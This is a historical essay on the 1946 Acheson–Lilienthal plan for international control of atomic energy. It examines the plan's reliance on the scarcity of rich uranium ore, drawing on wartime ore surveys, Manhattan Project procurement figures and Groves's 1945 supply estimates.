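# The uranium scarcity assumption behind the 1946 plan for international control of raw materials

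## Uranium, ore and the 1946 plan

In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international body should own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. Five consultants to the US State Department wrote the report, which soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after Dean Acheson, whose committee had appointed them, and David Lilienthal, who chaired them. They wanted to prevent an atomic arms race by taking the dangerous parts of the industry out of national control, beginning with the mines.

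The consultants' case rested partly on geology. They understood from experts that rich uranium ore forms only in a few special settings, so there would be few places to control. Prospectors later found large deposits in many countries, though these finds would not necessarily have wrecked the plan. A similar question applies to some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, which depend on how few companies can make the most advanced chips.

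### Why uranium

Atomic bombs and nuclear reactors both rely on fission, in which a heavy atomic nucleus splits and releases energy and neutrons. These neutrons may split other nuclei in turn. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the US government's public account of the bomb project in 1945, and his chapter *Statement Of The Problem* lists four things that can happen to a neutron. It can escape from the material, uranium can absorb it without splitting, an impurity can absorb it, or it can cause another fission. A chain reaction sustains itself only if, on average, each fission produces enough neutrons to cover the first three losses and still cause another fission.

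Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, but only if the neutrons are slowed down. It is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent, or one part in 140, is uranium-235, the isotope that keeps the reaction going. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are the most likely to split uranium-235. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons without splitting over a range of speeds in between.

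The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard proposed to get round this by setting lumps of uranium in a large block of graphite. Neutrons that leave one lump slow down as they collide with carbon atoms, and most are below the troublesome range by the time they meet uranium again. The block has to be big because neutrons escape through its surface while fission goes on throughout its volume. It also has to be very pure, since a few parts per million of any of many impurities are enough to stop the reaction.

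Thorium, the other metal in the plan, cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own or with any natural material except uranium. Fast neutrons can split it, but slow ones cannot. Inside a reactor that runs on uranium, thorium absorbs neutrons and turns into uranium-233, which works as a nuclear fuel and as an explosive. Thorium is therefore dangerous only in the hands of someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that complete control of uranium would be a sufficient safeguard as far as raw materials went, but it included thorium in case some uranium escaped control.

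The 1946 plan also considered fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, and ruled it out on earth for the foreseeable future. Four years later the United States was working on fusion weapons, but these still depended on uranium. Sumner Pike, acting chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Acheson in 1950 that no such weapon seemed possible without a fission explosion to start it. He knew of no discovery that would allow the large-scale release of atomic energy from anything but uranium or thorium. The one possible way he saw around the need for natural uranium was a machine, then under development, for generating neutrons electrically. If it worked on a large scale, it would convert thorium into uranium-233 without natural uranium, and thorium might then need controls as strict as uranium's.

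### From the mine to the bomb

A graphite pile of natural uranium gives off heat but does not explode. A bomb needs concentrated fuel because the reaction has to run through much of the material in the instant before the device blows itself apart. To become that fuel, ore first goes to a mill, which removes most of the waste rock and ships the concentrate to a refinery. The refinery purifies it into uranium metal or a uranium compound. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) describes the two routes from there to a weapon.

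One route is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant must separate them by their slight difference in weight. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Americans turned uranium into a gas and forced it through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross a little faster. One pass separates very little, so the plant repeated the step many times. Oak Ridge also used magnets, which bend the path of the lighter isotope more sharply.

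The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays, in two stages, into plutonium-239. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so a chemical plant can extract it, which is easier than separating isotopes. The Americans made plutonium this way at Hanford, in Washington state.

Even on the lowest estimate, a uranium industry that was small by the standards of mining could supply a large arsenal. The UN commission's scientists estimated how many bombs could be made from a thousand tons of uranium a year, roughly the trade press's figure for world output in 1939. A thousand tons contain about 7,000 kilograms of uranium-235. The scientists had only published information to work with, and the published range for the amount in one bomb was a 1941 prediction of between 2 and 100 kilograms. Their estimate was therefore 70 to 3,500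 bombs a year, if all the uranium-235 went into weapons.

They also pointed out that diverting material later in the chain poses a more immediate danger, because fewer steps remain before a bomb. Mining is the stage furthest from a bomb and the only one that both routes share with every peaceful use.

### Grade, reserves and resources

Ore grade is the share of a rock's weight that is the wanted material. For uranium, miners usually quote the share of uranium oxide (U3O8), the form in which the industry often counts output and reserves. Uranium makes up about 85 percent of the oxide's weight.

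Wartime geologists estimated that the better ore on the Colorado Plateau, in the western United States, averaged 0.20 percent uranium oxide, according to Chenoweth's *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (1997). A 2,000-pound ton of that ore holds 4 pounds of oxide, which contain 3.4 pounds of uranium, including about 11 grams of uranium-235. The best ore from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo contained about 65 percent oxide, or some 1,300 pounds per ton.

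Crustal abundance is the average share of an element in the rocks of the earth's crust, whether or not anyone can mine it. Smyth gave 4 parts per million for uranium and 12 for thorium. By his figure, the Colorado ore is about 400 times as rich in uranium as average crustal rock, though it is poor compared with Shinkolobwe's. An element can be plentiful in the crust but hard to obtain if most of it is thinly spread.

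Reserves are known ore that miners can extract at current prices with current methods. Resources include the reserves and also material that is inferred, undiscovered, or too costly to mine at present. A higher price can make some of that material part of the reserves. In a post-war estimate, the U.S. Geological Survey used its own classification, based on the quality of the evidence. It counted a deposit as a known reserve once geologists had sampled it and could estimate its tonnage and grade reasonably reliably. It listed predictions about untested ground as potential resources.

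Estimates of uranium reserves can differ several-fold depending on which categories of ore they count. The wartime geologists estimated that the Colorado Plateau held 16.5 million pounds of uranium oxide, counting ore they classed as positive, indicated or inferred. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the atomic programme in 1947, later put the entire country's reserves for that year at 4.4 million pounds. According to Chenoweth, the commission's figure was lower because it apparently left out the inferred ore.

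### Where the wartime uranium came from

Before 1940 hardly anyone mined uranium for its own sake. Its ores always contain a little radium, which sold for about $15,000 a gram, and often contain vanadium, a metal that hardens steel. Companies mined the Colorado Plateau for radium from about 1910 to 1926 and for vanadium from 1936. The uranium was a by-product, sold in small amounts to potters and glassmakers as a colouring. Demand was so low that Union Minière, a Belgian company with thirty years' supply in stock, stopped mining at Shinkolobwe in 1937.

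People had therefore found most of the uranium deposits known in 1940 while looking for something else. Smyth listed deposits in Colorado, the Great Bear Lake region of northern Canada, Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia and the Belgian Congo, and added that there were many others, often of unexplored extent. After the war the U.S. Geological Survey remarked on how sudden the change had been. Geologists normally learn about a country's minerals over many years, but they had to learn about its uranium quickly.

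The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, bought nearly all its uranium from three places. Chenoweth takes the quantities from the Army's own history of the project:

| Source | Uranium oxide bought (pounds) | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shinkolobwe, Belgian Congo | 13,966,000 | 74% |
| Colorado Plateau, United States | 2,698,000 | 14% |
| Eldorado mine, Canada | 2,274,000 | 12% |
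| Total | 18,938,000 | 100% |

The National Park Service puts the Congo's share a little lower, at about two-thirds. Counting uranium from miscellaneous sources, including material that American teams recovered in Europe, gives a similar figure. On either count, one mine supplied most of the project's uranium. Union Minière had shipped more than a thousand tons of the mine's ore to a Staten Island warehouse in 1940 because it feared Germany would take over the Congo. The Army bought that ore in 1942, along with stockpiles still in Africa.

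The American share came mainly from waste. Vanadium mills in Colorado and Utah had piled up tailings, the ground rock that remains after processing, which still contained low concentrations of uranium. The Army's contractors reprocessed about three million tons of tailings. The domestic oxide cost about 77 cents a pound, compared with roughly $1.40 for the Congo's and $2.23 for Canada's. The UN commission's scientists saw this kind of by-product uranium as a problem because a control system would have to cover more than uranium mines, since the metal might also come from vanadium ores, old mine dumps and the slag heaps of chemical and metallurgical plants.

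### The plan and the year 1946

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared their support for international control of atomic energy. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow that December, the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should create a commission on the subject. The American government now needed a position, and on 7 January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee to prepare one. Acheson, his under secretary, chaired it. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of the country's wartime science, the lawyer John McCloy, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves also chaired the Combined Development Trust, which the United States and Britain had set up in 1944 to buy up and control uranium and thorium.

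The committee first met on 14 January and decided that it needed someone to assemble the facts. On 23 January, the day before the UN General Assembly created its Atomic Energy Commission, it appointed the five consultants. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold power. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. None of the five was a geologist, though Barnard and colleagues record that they spent days consulting geologists and other specialists. The consultants worked almost full time for more than seven weeks, took a draft to Acheson's committee in early March, revised it after long discussion and dated the final version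 16 March. The committee sent it to Byrnes the next day.

Oppenheimer had led the group to its central idea, an Atomic Development Authority. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes an Authority that would own or lease uranium and thorium wherever they occurred in useful quantities, survey the world for more, and run all the mines and refineries. It would also build and operate the enrichment plants and the large reactors that make bomb material. Governments and private groups could run smaller reactors under licence, for research, for medical and industrial isotopes and eventually for power. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contained an added material to make it less suitable for bombs. It would do its own research, even into atomic explosives, to remain the best-informed body in the field. Large-scale inspection would be limited to raw materials. The consultants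 hoped that firm control of ore and fuel would make elaborate inspection of anything else unnecessary, so the plan depended heavily on control of the mines.

On 17 March, the day the report reached Byrnes, President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States in the UN negotiations. Baruch was 75 and wary of presenting someone else's plan, but he adopted most of the report. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his main change was to demand penalties that no veto in the Security Council could block. The consultants had deliberately left punishment out of the report. Baruch presented his plan, known as the Baruch Plan, on 14 June, at the UN commission's first meeting. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning atomic weapons by treaty and only afterwards discussing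 how to ensure compliance.

Neither government changed its position in the following six months. The commission sent its first report to the Security Council on 31 December 1946, after a vote in which the Soviet Union abstained. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the negotiators gave up in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded its own atomic device (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*).

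## How the report argued from concentrated ore to international ownership

Barnard and the other consultants first asked whether inspectors could police a ban on atomic weapons while each country ran its own atomic industry, and concluded unanimously that inspectors could not. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to watch every step. One estimate was that a single porous-barrier enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individual workers as well as meters and accounts, and their presence would constantly call the host country's good faith into question. The consultants therefore looked for ways to reduce what inspectors had to check, and the geology of uranium seemed to offer one.

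### The argument in five steps

The report does not contain the argument about ore as a list. The pieces are spread over its chapters on the boundaries of the problem, on international rivalry and on the Authority's functions. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Nobody can make atomic explosives without uranium.
2. Uranium and thorium occur in high concentrations only under very special geological conditions.
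3. The areas that the Authority would have to survey, enter and control are therefore relatively limited.
4. One international body can therefore find the useful deposits and own or lease them all.
5. Once that body is the only lawful miner, any other uranium mine is a violation in itself, whatever its owner intends to do with the ore.

The consultants were surest of the claim that uranium is indispensable. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* contrasts uranium with common materials such as clay and iron. If people could soon get atomic energy from those, preventing its misuse would be vastly harder. The clay example came from a high official's reported prediction that clay would soon be a source of atomic energy. Barnard and colleagues answered that the physics was solid and that other laymen could check it with expert help. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's scientists agreed with them about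 the raw materials. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) includes their finding that uranium and thorium are the only sources of nuclear fuel, "as far as we know".

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* covers the geology in one cautious sentence. It is "apparently the view of the authorities", the report says, that rich ore forms only in special settings, and this "would seem to mean" that the areas to control are limited. The passage names no geologist, deposit or figure, so a reader in 1946 who could follow the physics still had to take the geology on trust. The consultants explained in their introduction that, for security reasons, they had left out some of the facts they relied on.

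The same passage gives another reason for optimism. Uranium and thorium had little commercial importance at the time, so few people had an innocent reason to mine them. This point does not depend on how much ore exists, but it matters a good deal to the idea that any unauthorised mine is a warning.

### Four meanings of "scarce"

Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that people in 1946 thought uranium ore was rare and therefore potentially controllable, but that by the 1950s it had proved more abundant, which made control of the mines unworkable. This fairly summarizes the outcome as many people see it, but "rare" can mean at least four things, and the consultants took a different position on each.

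| Meaning of "scarce" | The consultants' position | Part in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Low crustal abundance | They rejected it and called both elements relatively abundant | None |
| Few rich deposits | They accepted it on the experts' word, with a hedge | It supports the claim that the areas to control are limited |
| Few known deposits | They expected many more discoveries | It makes illegal mines easier to look for, at least at first |
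| Few owners | They saw an American, British and Canadian advantage that would not last | It helps to explain the rivalry over ore |

The consultants had good reason not to think uranium was scarce in total. Barnard and colleagues quoted an earlier report by four physicists, who had considered whether reactors could supply heat and power on the scale of world consumption. The physicists saw "no significant limitations" in the availability or cost of the basic materials. Oppenheimer was one of the four, and Thomas had advised them. The consultants also asked how the Authority should choose between mines when the world did not need all their output, which suggests they did not expect a shortage.

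None of this contradicts the claim that rich deposits are few. A handful of very large mines could supply the world as well as thousands of small ones, and would be much easier to control.

The number of known deposits depends on how hard people have looked. The search had barely begun, and the consultants wrote that many sources beyond the known supplies would clearly be found. Yet in the chapter on rivalry, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites "existing knowledge" of the world's uranium deposits as one reason for confidence that illegal mines would be detected. The two passages are consistent only if new deposits turn up in the same few kinds of setting as the old ones, so that geologists would know where to look. The consultants did not state this assumption, but the report's case for detection partly depends on it.

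The number of deposits does not determine how concentrated their ownership is, since a hundred mines could belong to one company or to a hundred governments. The consultants wrote that the United States shared part of its atomic monopoly, notably the availability of raw materials, with Britain and Canada. They did not propose to rely on that advantage, and under the plan no country would legally own raw materials.

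The consultants also saw concentration as part of the problem. Rich sources of uranium occur in relatively few places compared with oil, and the consultants feared that competition for them could produce intolerable tensions between countries. Barnard still held this view in December 1947, after the UN talks had stalled. In a lecture to Dartmouth students, *Atomic Energy Control* (Barnard, 1948), he blamed a "deadly international competition" on the relative scarcity and unequal distribution of uranium and thorium, "so far as anyone knows". The belief that rich deposits were few therefore made international ownership look both more practical and more urgent.

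### Why an unauthorised mine would be a "red light"

If countries are allowed to mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector at a mine sees the same shafts, trucks and mill whether the ore is going to a power station or a bomb plant. To catch a violation, the inspector has to measure how much ore comes out and how rich it is, follow it through the refinery, and compare the result with what the owner declared. Even then, a small shortfall might be theft, a measuring error or the start of a weapons programme.

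If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector needs to establish only that a mine exists and that the Authority does not run it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of such a mine a "red light" because other countries would not have to wait for evidence that someone was misusing the ore. It argues more generally that discovering an operation that should not exist is far easier than telling whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully.

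Barnard and colleagues also wanted danger signals that left other countries enough time to respond, and an illegal mine would give the longest notice. Their list of activities too dangerous to leave to governments included even prospecting for uranium, as well as operating enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Anyone running a secret weapons programme would therefore break the law again at each later stage.

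The rule determines whether a mine is legal, but inspectors still have to find the mine. If rich ore forms in only a few kinds of place, they can concentrate on those. The consultants expected the Authority's surveys to give it a better knowledge of uranium geology than any single country had, and so a better idea of where illegal mining could occur. Barnard made the same connection in the 1947 lecture. He described exploring the world for deposits as the Authority's first duty, because it could not know whether someone was secretly mining ore without knowing where the ore was.

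The consultants did not think that the Authority would find every mine, and they conceded that camouflage or a remote location could make an illegal operation much harder to detect. But they thought nobody could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb, because it was so large and involved so many conspicuous undertakings. Barnard later listed some of the signs, none of which depends on how common uranium is: separating isotopes takes enormous amounts of electricity, making plutonium produces heat that must be released, and instruments can detect radioactive dust.

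Barnard and colleagues also accepted that no single stage between the mine and the bomb could be controlled reliably enough from outside to serve as the only safeguard. Controlling the mines was meant to make later stages easier to control. If it failed, the later safeguards would still exist, but the Authority would need more of the intrusive inspection that the consultants had set out to avoid. They wrote that the faster the Authority gained control of raw materials, the better its chance of doing without the most burdensome kinds of inspection.

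### Provisions for new discoveries and mistakes

The consultants wanted arrangements that would probably hold for "the next decade or two", with enough flexibility to change after that. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they judged that a system covering only uranium and thorium would meet this test. If another material later turned out to be usable, adding it to a working system would be easier than setting up the system had been. They gave no separate estimate of how long the geological advice would hold.

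Several other provisions allowed for the possibility that the geology was wrong or incomplete. The Authority would survey the world continuously, so a new deposit would come under its control when found. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would also give it the right to return to any region "in the light of new knowledge". This right mattered because the consultants hoped to need less access as geologists ruled out areas, and a new theory of how ore forms might make a ruled-out area look promising.

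If the Authority suspected a violation somewhere it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country concerned to let the inspectors in. The consultants offered this only as a possibility worth exploring, and a request would do little against a government that was hiding a mine.

The Authority would also study how to recover uranium from materials that contain only a little of it. The consultants therefore allowed for the possibility that rock then considered worthless would become useful. If research made some poor source usable, the Authority would be well placed to know which deposits to take over next. But others might learn this too, because Barnard and colleagues expected that there would be no secrets about atomic energy once the plan was in full operation. A published method for extracting uranium from poor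 rock would be as useful to a secret miner as to the Authority.

The controls on thorium were a safeguard in case some uranium escaped control. They would have made it illegal to stockpile thorium, and they were convenient because uranium and thorium occur together in some deposits.

The order of the steps was perhaps the plan's most useful protection. Barnard and colleagues made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and suggested that its charter might require it to certify satisfactory control of them before taking on certain other functions. If the geological survey had gone badly, governments could have found out before the United States had handed over everything else. The consultants called making such a survey reliable, without making it prohibitively difficult, a major technical problem.

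### Where the argument could fail

Some steps in the report's argument have little to do with how much ore there is. The claim that uranium is indispensable, for example, would hold even if every country had plenty of it. Only new physics, such as a way to make a bomb without uranium or thorium, could prove it wrong.

The argument from ore in limited areas to international ownership depends more on politics than on geology. Even if all the rich ore lay in five countries, one of them could refuse to give up its deposits. The consultants left open how to compensate countries and private owners for their deposits, and how to keep stockpiles from building up in one country. Barnard said in 1947 that acquiring all the raw materials would be "a matter of enormous difficulty", and that compensation alone could lead to long and heated argument.

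The "red light" rule does not require ownership either. In *Atomic Explosives* (May 1946), Oppenheimer considered a treaty under which countries would give up all mining and refining of uranium, with inspectors to enforce it. Any mine would then be a violation, and no international body would need to own one. Oppenheimer thought this might conceivably work but doubted it, partly because the inspectors' job would be too dreary and repressive to attract good people. The treaty would also deny the world the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

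Barnard at first wanted to stop all production of fissionable materials, until Lilienthal and Thomas argued that an authority that only prohibited things would win little support. By late 1947 some people who knew the subject were returning to the idea of controlling uranium at the mine or in the ground and building no plants. The case for an Authority that runs mines therefore depends on a wish to use atomic energy and a belief that an organisation with constructive work to do will be better at policing, as well as on the concentration of ore.

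The report's weakest inference is that rich ore must lie in limited areas because it forms only under special geological conditions. Those conditions may not be rare. A particular combination of rock, heat and water might occur on every continent, and geologists might not yet have recognised all the combinations that produce rich ore. If rich deposits proved common, controlling only limited areas would not be enough. Owning all the deposits would be more expensive and involve more governments, though it would still be possible in principle. An unauthorised mine would remain a violation, but inspectors would have more places to search. Rivalry over ore might ease, however, since a country with good deposits of its own has less reason to compete for someone else's.

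The argument from concentrated ore to international ownership would fail if poor ore proved usable, even if the geologists were completely right about rich ore. Their advice concerned high concentrations, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the Authority control wherever uranium and thorium occur in "useful quantities". These are the same places only if poor ore is useless. Whether ore is useful depends on what someone will pay for it, and a government that wants a bomb may pay far more than a mining company would. The Manhattan Project had already used poor material from the vanadium tailings of the Colorado Plateau.

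Poorer ore gives a government more places to mine secretly, but it requires a larger operation, which is harder to hide. The top of the published range for one bomb is 100 kilograms of uranium-235. With no processing losses, supplying that much would take about 28 tons of the best Shinkolobwe ore, about 9,000 tons of average Colorado ore, or nearly 4 million tons of average crustal rock, at Smyth's figure of 4 parts per million.

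A large mine is less suspicious if it already produces something else. A vanadium mine has a lawful reason to exist, so finding one would not prove a violation, and inspectors would again have to measure where its uranium went. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* partly addresses this by having the Authority sell by-products such as vanadium and radium from its own mines, and perhaps leave some types of deposit unworked because they would be too hard to audit. That is manageable for a few vanadium mines, but if uranium were worth recovering from the ores or waste of more common metals, the Authority would have to run or audit a much larger part of the mining industry.

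## The secret wartime survey and its critics

Most of what the American government knew about the world's uranium in early 1946 came from a survey that the Army had secretly started three years before. In February 1943 the Manhattan Project decided to learn as much as possible about uranium and thorium everywhere, and it chose an existing company, Union Carbide, to do the work. Union Carbide was a chemical company and already a main contractor at Oak Ridge, and its vanadium subsidiary supplied the project with uranium from Colorado. It created the Union Mines Development Corporation, which took an office in New York and posed as a large international mining company interested in tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium. The government repaid the corporation's costs and allowed it no profit.

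### How Union Mines counted ore

Much of the survey took place in libraries. Chenoweth reports that Union Mines staff examined about 67,000 volumes, more than half of them in foreign languages, and wrote up every recorded occurrence of uranium ore. Field parties of geologists and mining engineers went to more than 20 foreign countries and 36 American states. Other staff improved the instruments, including a portable Geiger counter for use in the field, and looked for ways to concentrate nearly every type of uranium ore.

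A library search can find only the uranium that somebody has already noticed and written about. The U.S. Geological Survey ran its own search inside the United States, and in an internal report from about 1946, *Proposed program for and present status of the Geological Survey's investigation*, Butler, Killeen and colleagues warned that the data from before 1943 covered only the more obvious and high-grade deposits. Many radioactive minerals occur in particles too small to recognise by eye, so a geologist without a counter or a chemical laboratory could miss them.

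Union Mines did most of its fieldwork on the Colorado Plateau. By February 1944 it had 48 geologists and engineers there, in 11 field parties. They mapped every known exposure of the Salt Wash, the layer of rock that held nearly all the known ore. They calculated reserves from chemical tests on 3,000 channel samples, which are strips of rock cut across the face of the ore, and from a limited number of holes that two mining companies had already drilled.

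The surveyors sorted each block of ore by certainty (positive, indicated or inferred) and by grade. Grade 1 held at least 0.15 percent uranium oxide, Grade 2 between 0.08 and 0.15 percent, and Grade 3 less than that. Their total of 16.5 million pounds of oxide covers only Grades 1 and 2, or about 4.1 million tons of ore. Three-quarters of the oxide was in Colorado and most of the rest in Utah. New Mexico, which later became a leading producer, had 9,240 pounds. Benjamin Webber, the chief field geologist, thought undiscovered ore might add four million pounds to the Plateau's total.

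The total has some large gaps. Union Mines studied only rocks already known to contain vanadium with uranium, and it looked at the Chinle, a promising formation, in only one district of Utah. It counted nothing on the property of the Vanadium Corporation of America, which refused to let in geologists from a company it knew was connected with a competitor. Union Mines also recommended drilling to look for more ore, but the Army never approved it.

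The work was nevertheless very good within those limits. Geologists from the Atomic Energy Commission later used the maps to plan their own drilling and found that Union Mines had missed very few mineralised outcrops in the Salt Wash. The estimate was therefore a careful count of ore visible at the surface or in existing mines, but it was much less informative about buried ore or uranium in rocks that nobody had thought to test.

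### Billions of tons of poor rock

In 1944 the Geological Survey began searching some of those other rocks, testing hundreds of samples from American mines, mills and smelters for radioactivity and sending four field parties to areas away from the known Colorado ore. From October it coordinated the work with the Manhattan Project. By the time of the internal report, it had examined more than 4,700 samples and covered 31 states and Alaska.

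At first the Survey took an interest in anything that contained more than 0.005 percent uranium or thorium. Butler and colleagues found that material of this grade would run to billions of tons, so they doubled the threshold and expected to raise it again. The largest deposits they listed were these:

| Deposit | Rock (tons) | Uranium in the rock | Uranium (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pebble phosphate, Florida | 3.5 billion | 0.015% | 525,000 |
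| Phosphoria formation, Idaho, Wyoming and Utah | 600 million | 0.011% | 65,000 |
| Phosphoria formation, Montana | 140 million | 0.009% | 12,500 |
| Chattanooga shale, Tennessee | 40 million | 0.007% | 2,800 |
| Carnotite ore, Colorado and Utah | 1 million | 0.14% | 1,400 |

Carnotite is the uranium and vanadium mineral of the Colorado Plateau. The Florida phosphate, which companies were already mining for fertiliser, held about 65 times as much uranium as the Manhattan Project bought from all its main sources during the war.

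Florida still could not replace the Congo in 1946. Butler and colleagues described nearly every domestic source except the carnotite as "distinctly submarginal" beside the Congolese and Canadian ores, and they still considered the carnotite the best uranium immediately available in the country. A ton of Florida phosphate held less than a tenth as much uranium as a ton of average Colorado ore. But people who had seen these figures had to conclude that the United States lacked rich ore, or a cheap way to use poor ore, rather than uranium itself.

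The two surveys also disagreed about the carnotite. Union Mines estimated 16.5 million pounds of oxide, which contains about 7,000 tons of uranium, five times the Survey's figure. The Survey gave its tonnages only as orders of magnitude and may have included less ground. Still, both teams worked for the same government in the same few years, and this was the best-studied uranium district in the country. Estimates for places like Manchuria or Argentina can hardly have been more reliable.

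Ideas about where to look for uranium were changing too. Butler and colleagues listed sandstone, limestone and coal as generally unfavourable rocks, although they noted that the Colorado ores lay in sandstone and that special conditions could produce exceptions. About five years later, McKelvey, Page and colleagues included maps of uranium-bearing sandstones and limestones, and of areas with uranium-bearing coal, in *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium*. This matters because the 1946 plan relied on geologists to say which parts of the world inspectors could safely ignore.

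### What the Trust bought

While Union Mines looked for ore, the Trust tried to buy it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the Trust's purposes were to secure the Manhattan Project's supply and to keep uranium and thorium from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Groves used the survey's findings to decide which supplies to pursue.

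Between the Trust's creation in June 1944 and his resignation from it in 1947, Groves deposited $37.5 million in a special account that escaped the usual auditing, according to the encyclopedia article *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. In 1944 the Trust bought 3.44 million pounds of oxide ore from the Belgian Congo. In 1945 it persuaded the Belgian government to give it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine. The Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed the same year to protect their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. Brazil and the Dutch East Indies both had monazite sands, a source of thorium.

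Buying up a material works best when there are few sellers and none of them wants the bomb. Shinkolobwe suited the Trust well because a single contract with a friendly government secured the world's richest known ore. The method could do nothing about uranium inside the Soviet Union and little about ore in countries under Soviet influence. It also became more expensive with each new discovery, because the Trust would have to buy the new deposit or let someone else have it.

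### Groves's letter of 3 December 1945

By the end of 1945 the Trust had drawn its information together. In a letter to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, gave its conclusions in ten short points. Patterson received it as chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, through which the United States, Britain and Canada coordinated their atomic work. The letter gives shares for several kinds of supply:

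| What Groves counted | Share held by the Trust's group of countries | Share held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be developed commercially | 60%, in South Africa | 40%, in Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35%, in the United States and India | 65%, in the Soviet Union and Argentina |
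| Thorium supply | About 65%, in India and Brazil | About 35% |

People often misstate the well-known 97 percent figure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, for example, reports that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium ore, but Groves wrote about output from countries that were producing at the time. His figure therefore excluded any country that had no mine, even if it had an enormous deposit. The list of producing countries mostly reflected where people had once looked for radium and vanadium.

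As the definition widens, the Trust's share falls to 60 percent for large deposits that companies could develop soon, and to 35 percent for those that a government might eventually develop if it ignored the cost. These percentages describe separate groups of deposits, so they can't be added together or read as a forecast of a single market. The letter also gives no tonnages. This is a serious omission, because the 65 percent outside the Trust's share could be very little uranium or enough for many bombs.

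Groves still drew a reassuring conclusion by considering industrial power as well as ore. He thought only the Soviet Union, and possibly Sweden, had enough of both to challenge the Trust's countries in the near future. He considered Soviet ore far inferior and thought the Soviets probably could not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded." Argentina and Brazil might become rivals in ten years or more, but only if they industrialized to a degree that then seemed improbable.

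The condition about costs was a weak point, because the United States had just shown how much a government would spend to get a bomb. Groves listed the Soviet Union as one of the two main holders of low-grade ore, yet he seems to have treated disregard for cost as a remote possibility when it was perhaps the most likely Soviet response.

Geological reasoning suggested that prospectors might well find uranium in unexplored parts of China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, now Angola. Groves did not dispute this, but argued that such places lacked the industry and technical skill to become rivals in the foreseeable future. He may have been right about Manchuria acting alone, but an industrial country without uranium could buy or seize ore from elsewhere, and the Manhattan Project had itself relied on ore from the Congo.

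All these opinions depended on the assumption that an atomic energy project needs a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Butler and colleagues also used 100 tons as the cut-off for their table of domestic reserves. That much is hard to accumulate for a country that depends on a small mine. Joachimsthal, in Czechoslovakia, produced 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year before the war. At that rate, accumulating 100 tons of uranium would take six to eight years.

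The Trust's test was much easier to meet for a country that could use low-grade ore. A hundred tons of uranium would take about 60,000 tons of average Colorado ore, or about 670,000 tons of Florida phosphate. The Survey listed American deposits with at least that much uranium in ten states, though most of the deposits were very dilute. The number of countries that could pass the test therefore depended heavily on what grade of ore they could use, and the letter included no estimate of this.

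Groves called the survey's figures rough approximations that reflected constantly changing factors. Although he was in charge of buying up the supply, he told Patterson that it was impossible to acquire complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium. Finally, he asked for the highest secrecy, to keep the information from foreign governments and from American citizens who might try to profit from it.

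### How long the Soviet Union would need

Groves expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. In a September 1944 memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated that any nation with good technical and scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. Both men later sat with Groves on Acheson's committee, so the members who received the consultants' draft in March 1946 disagreed by a factor of about five on how much time was available for a control plan.

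Most official opinion fell in between. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton finds a consensus among intelligence officers, scientists, soldiers and politicians that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

Ore was only a small part of Groves's case that the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb. War on the Rocks notes that he grew more confident as each industrialist testified about what it took to build the American plants. In the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948, he argued that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb in less than a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The porous-barrier plant at Oak Ridge alone had needed 12,000 construction drawings. He also thought the Soviet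 Union had too little precision industry and too few skilled workers and scientists.

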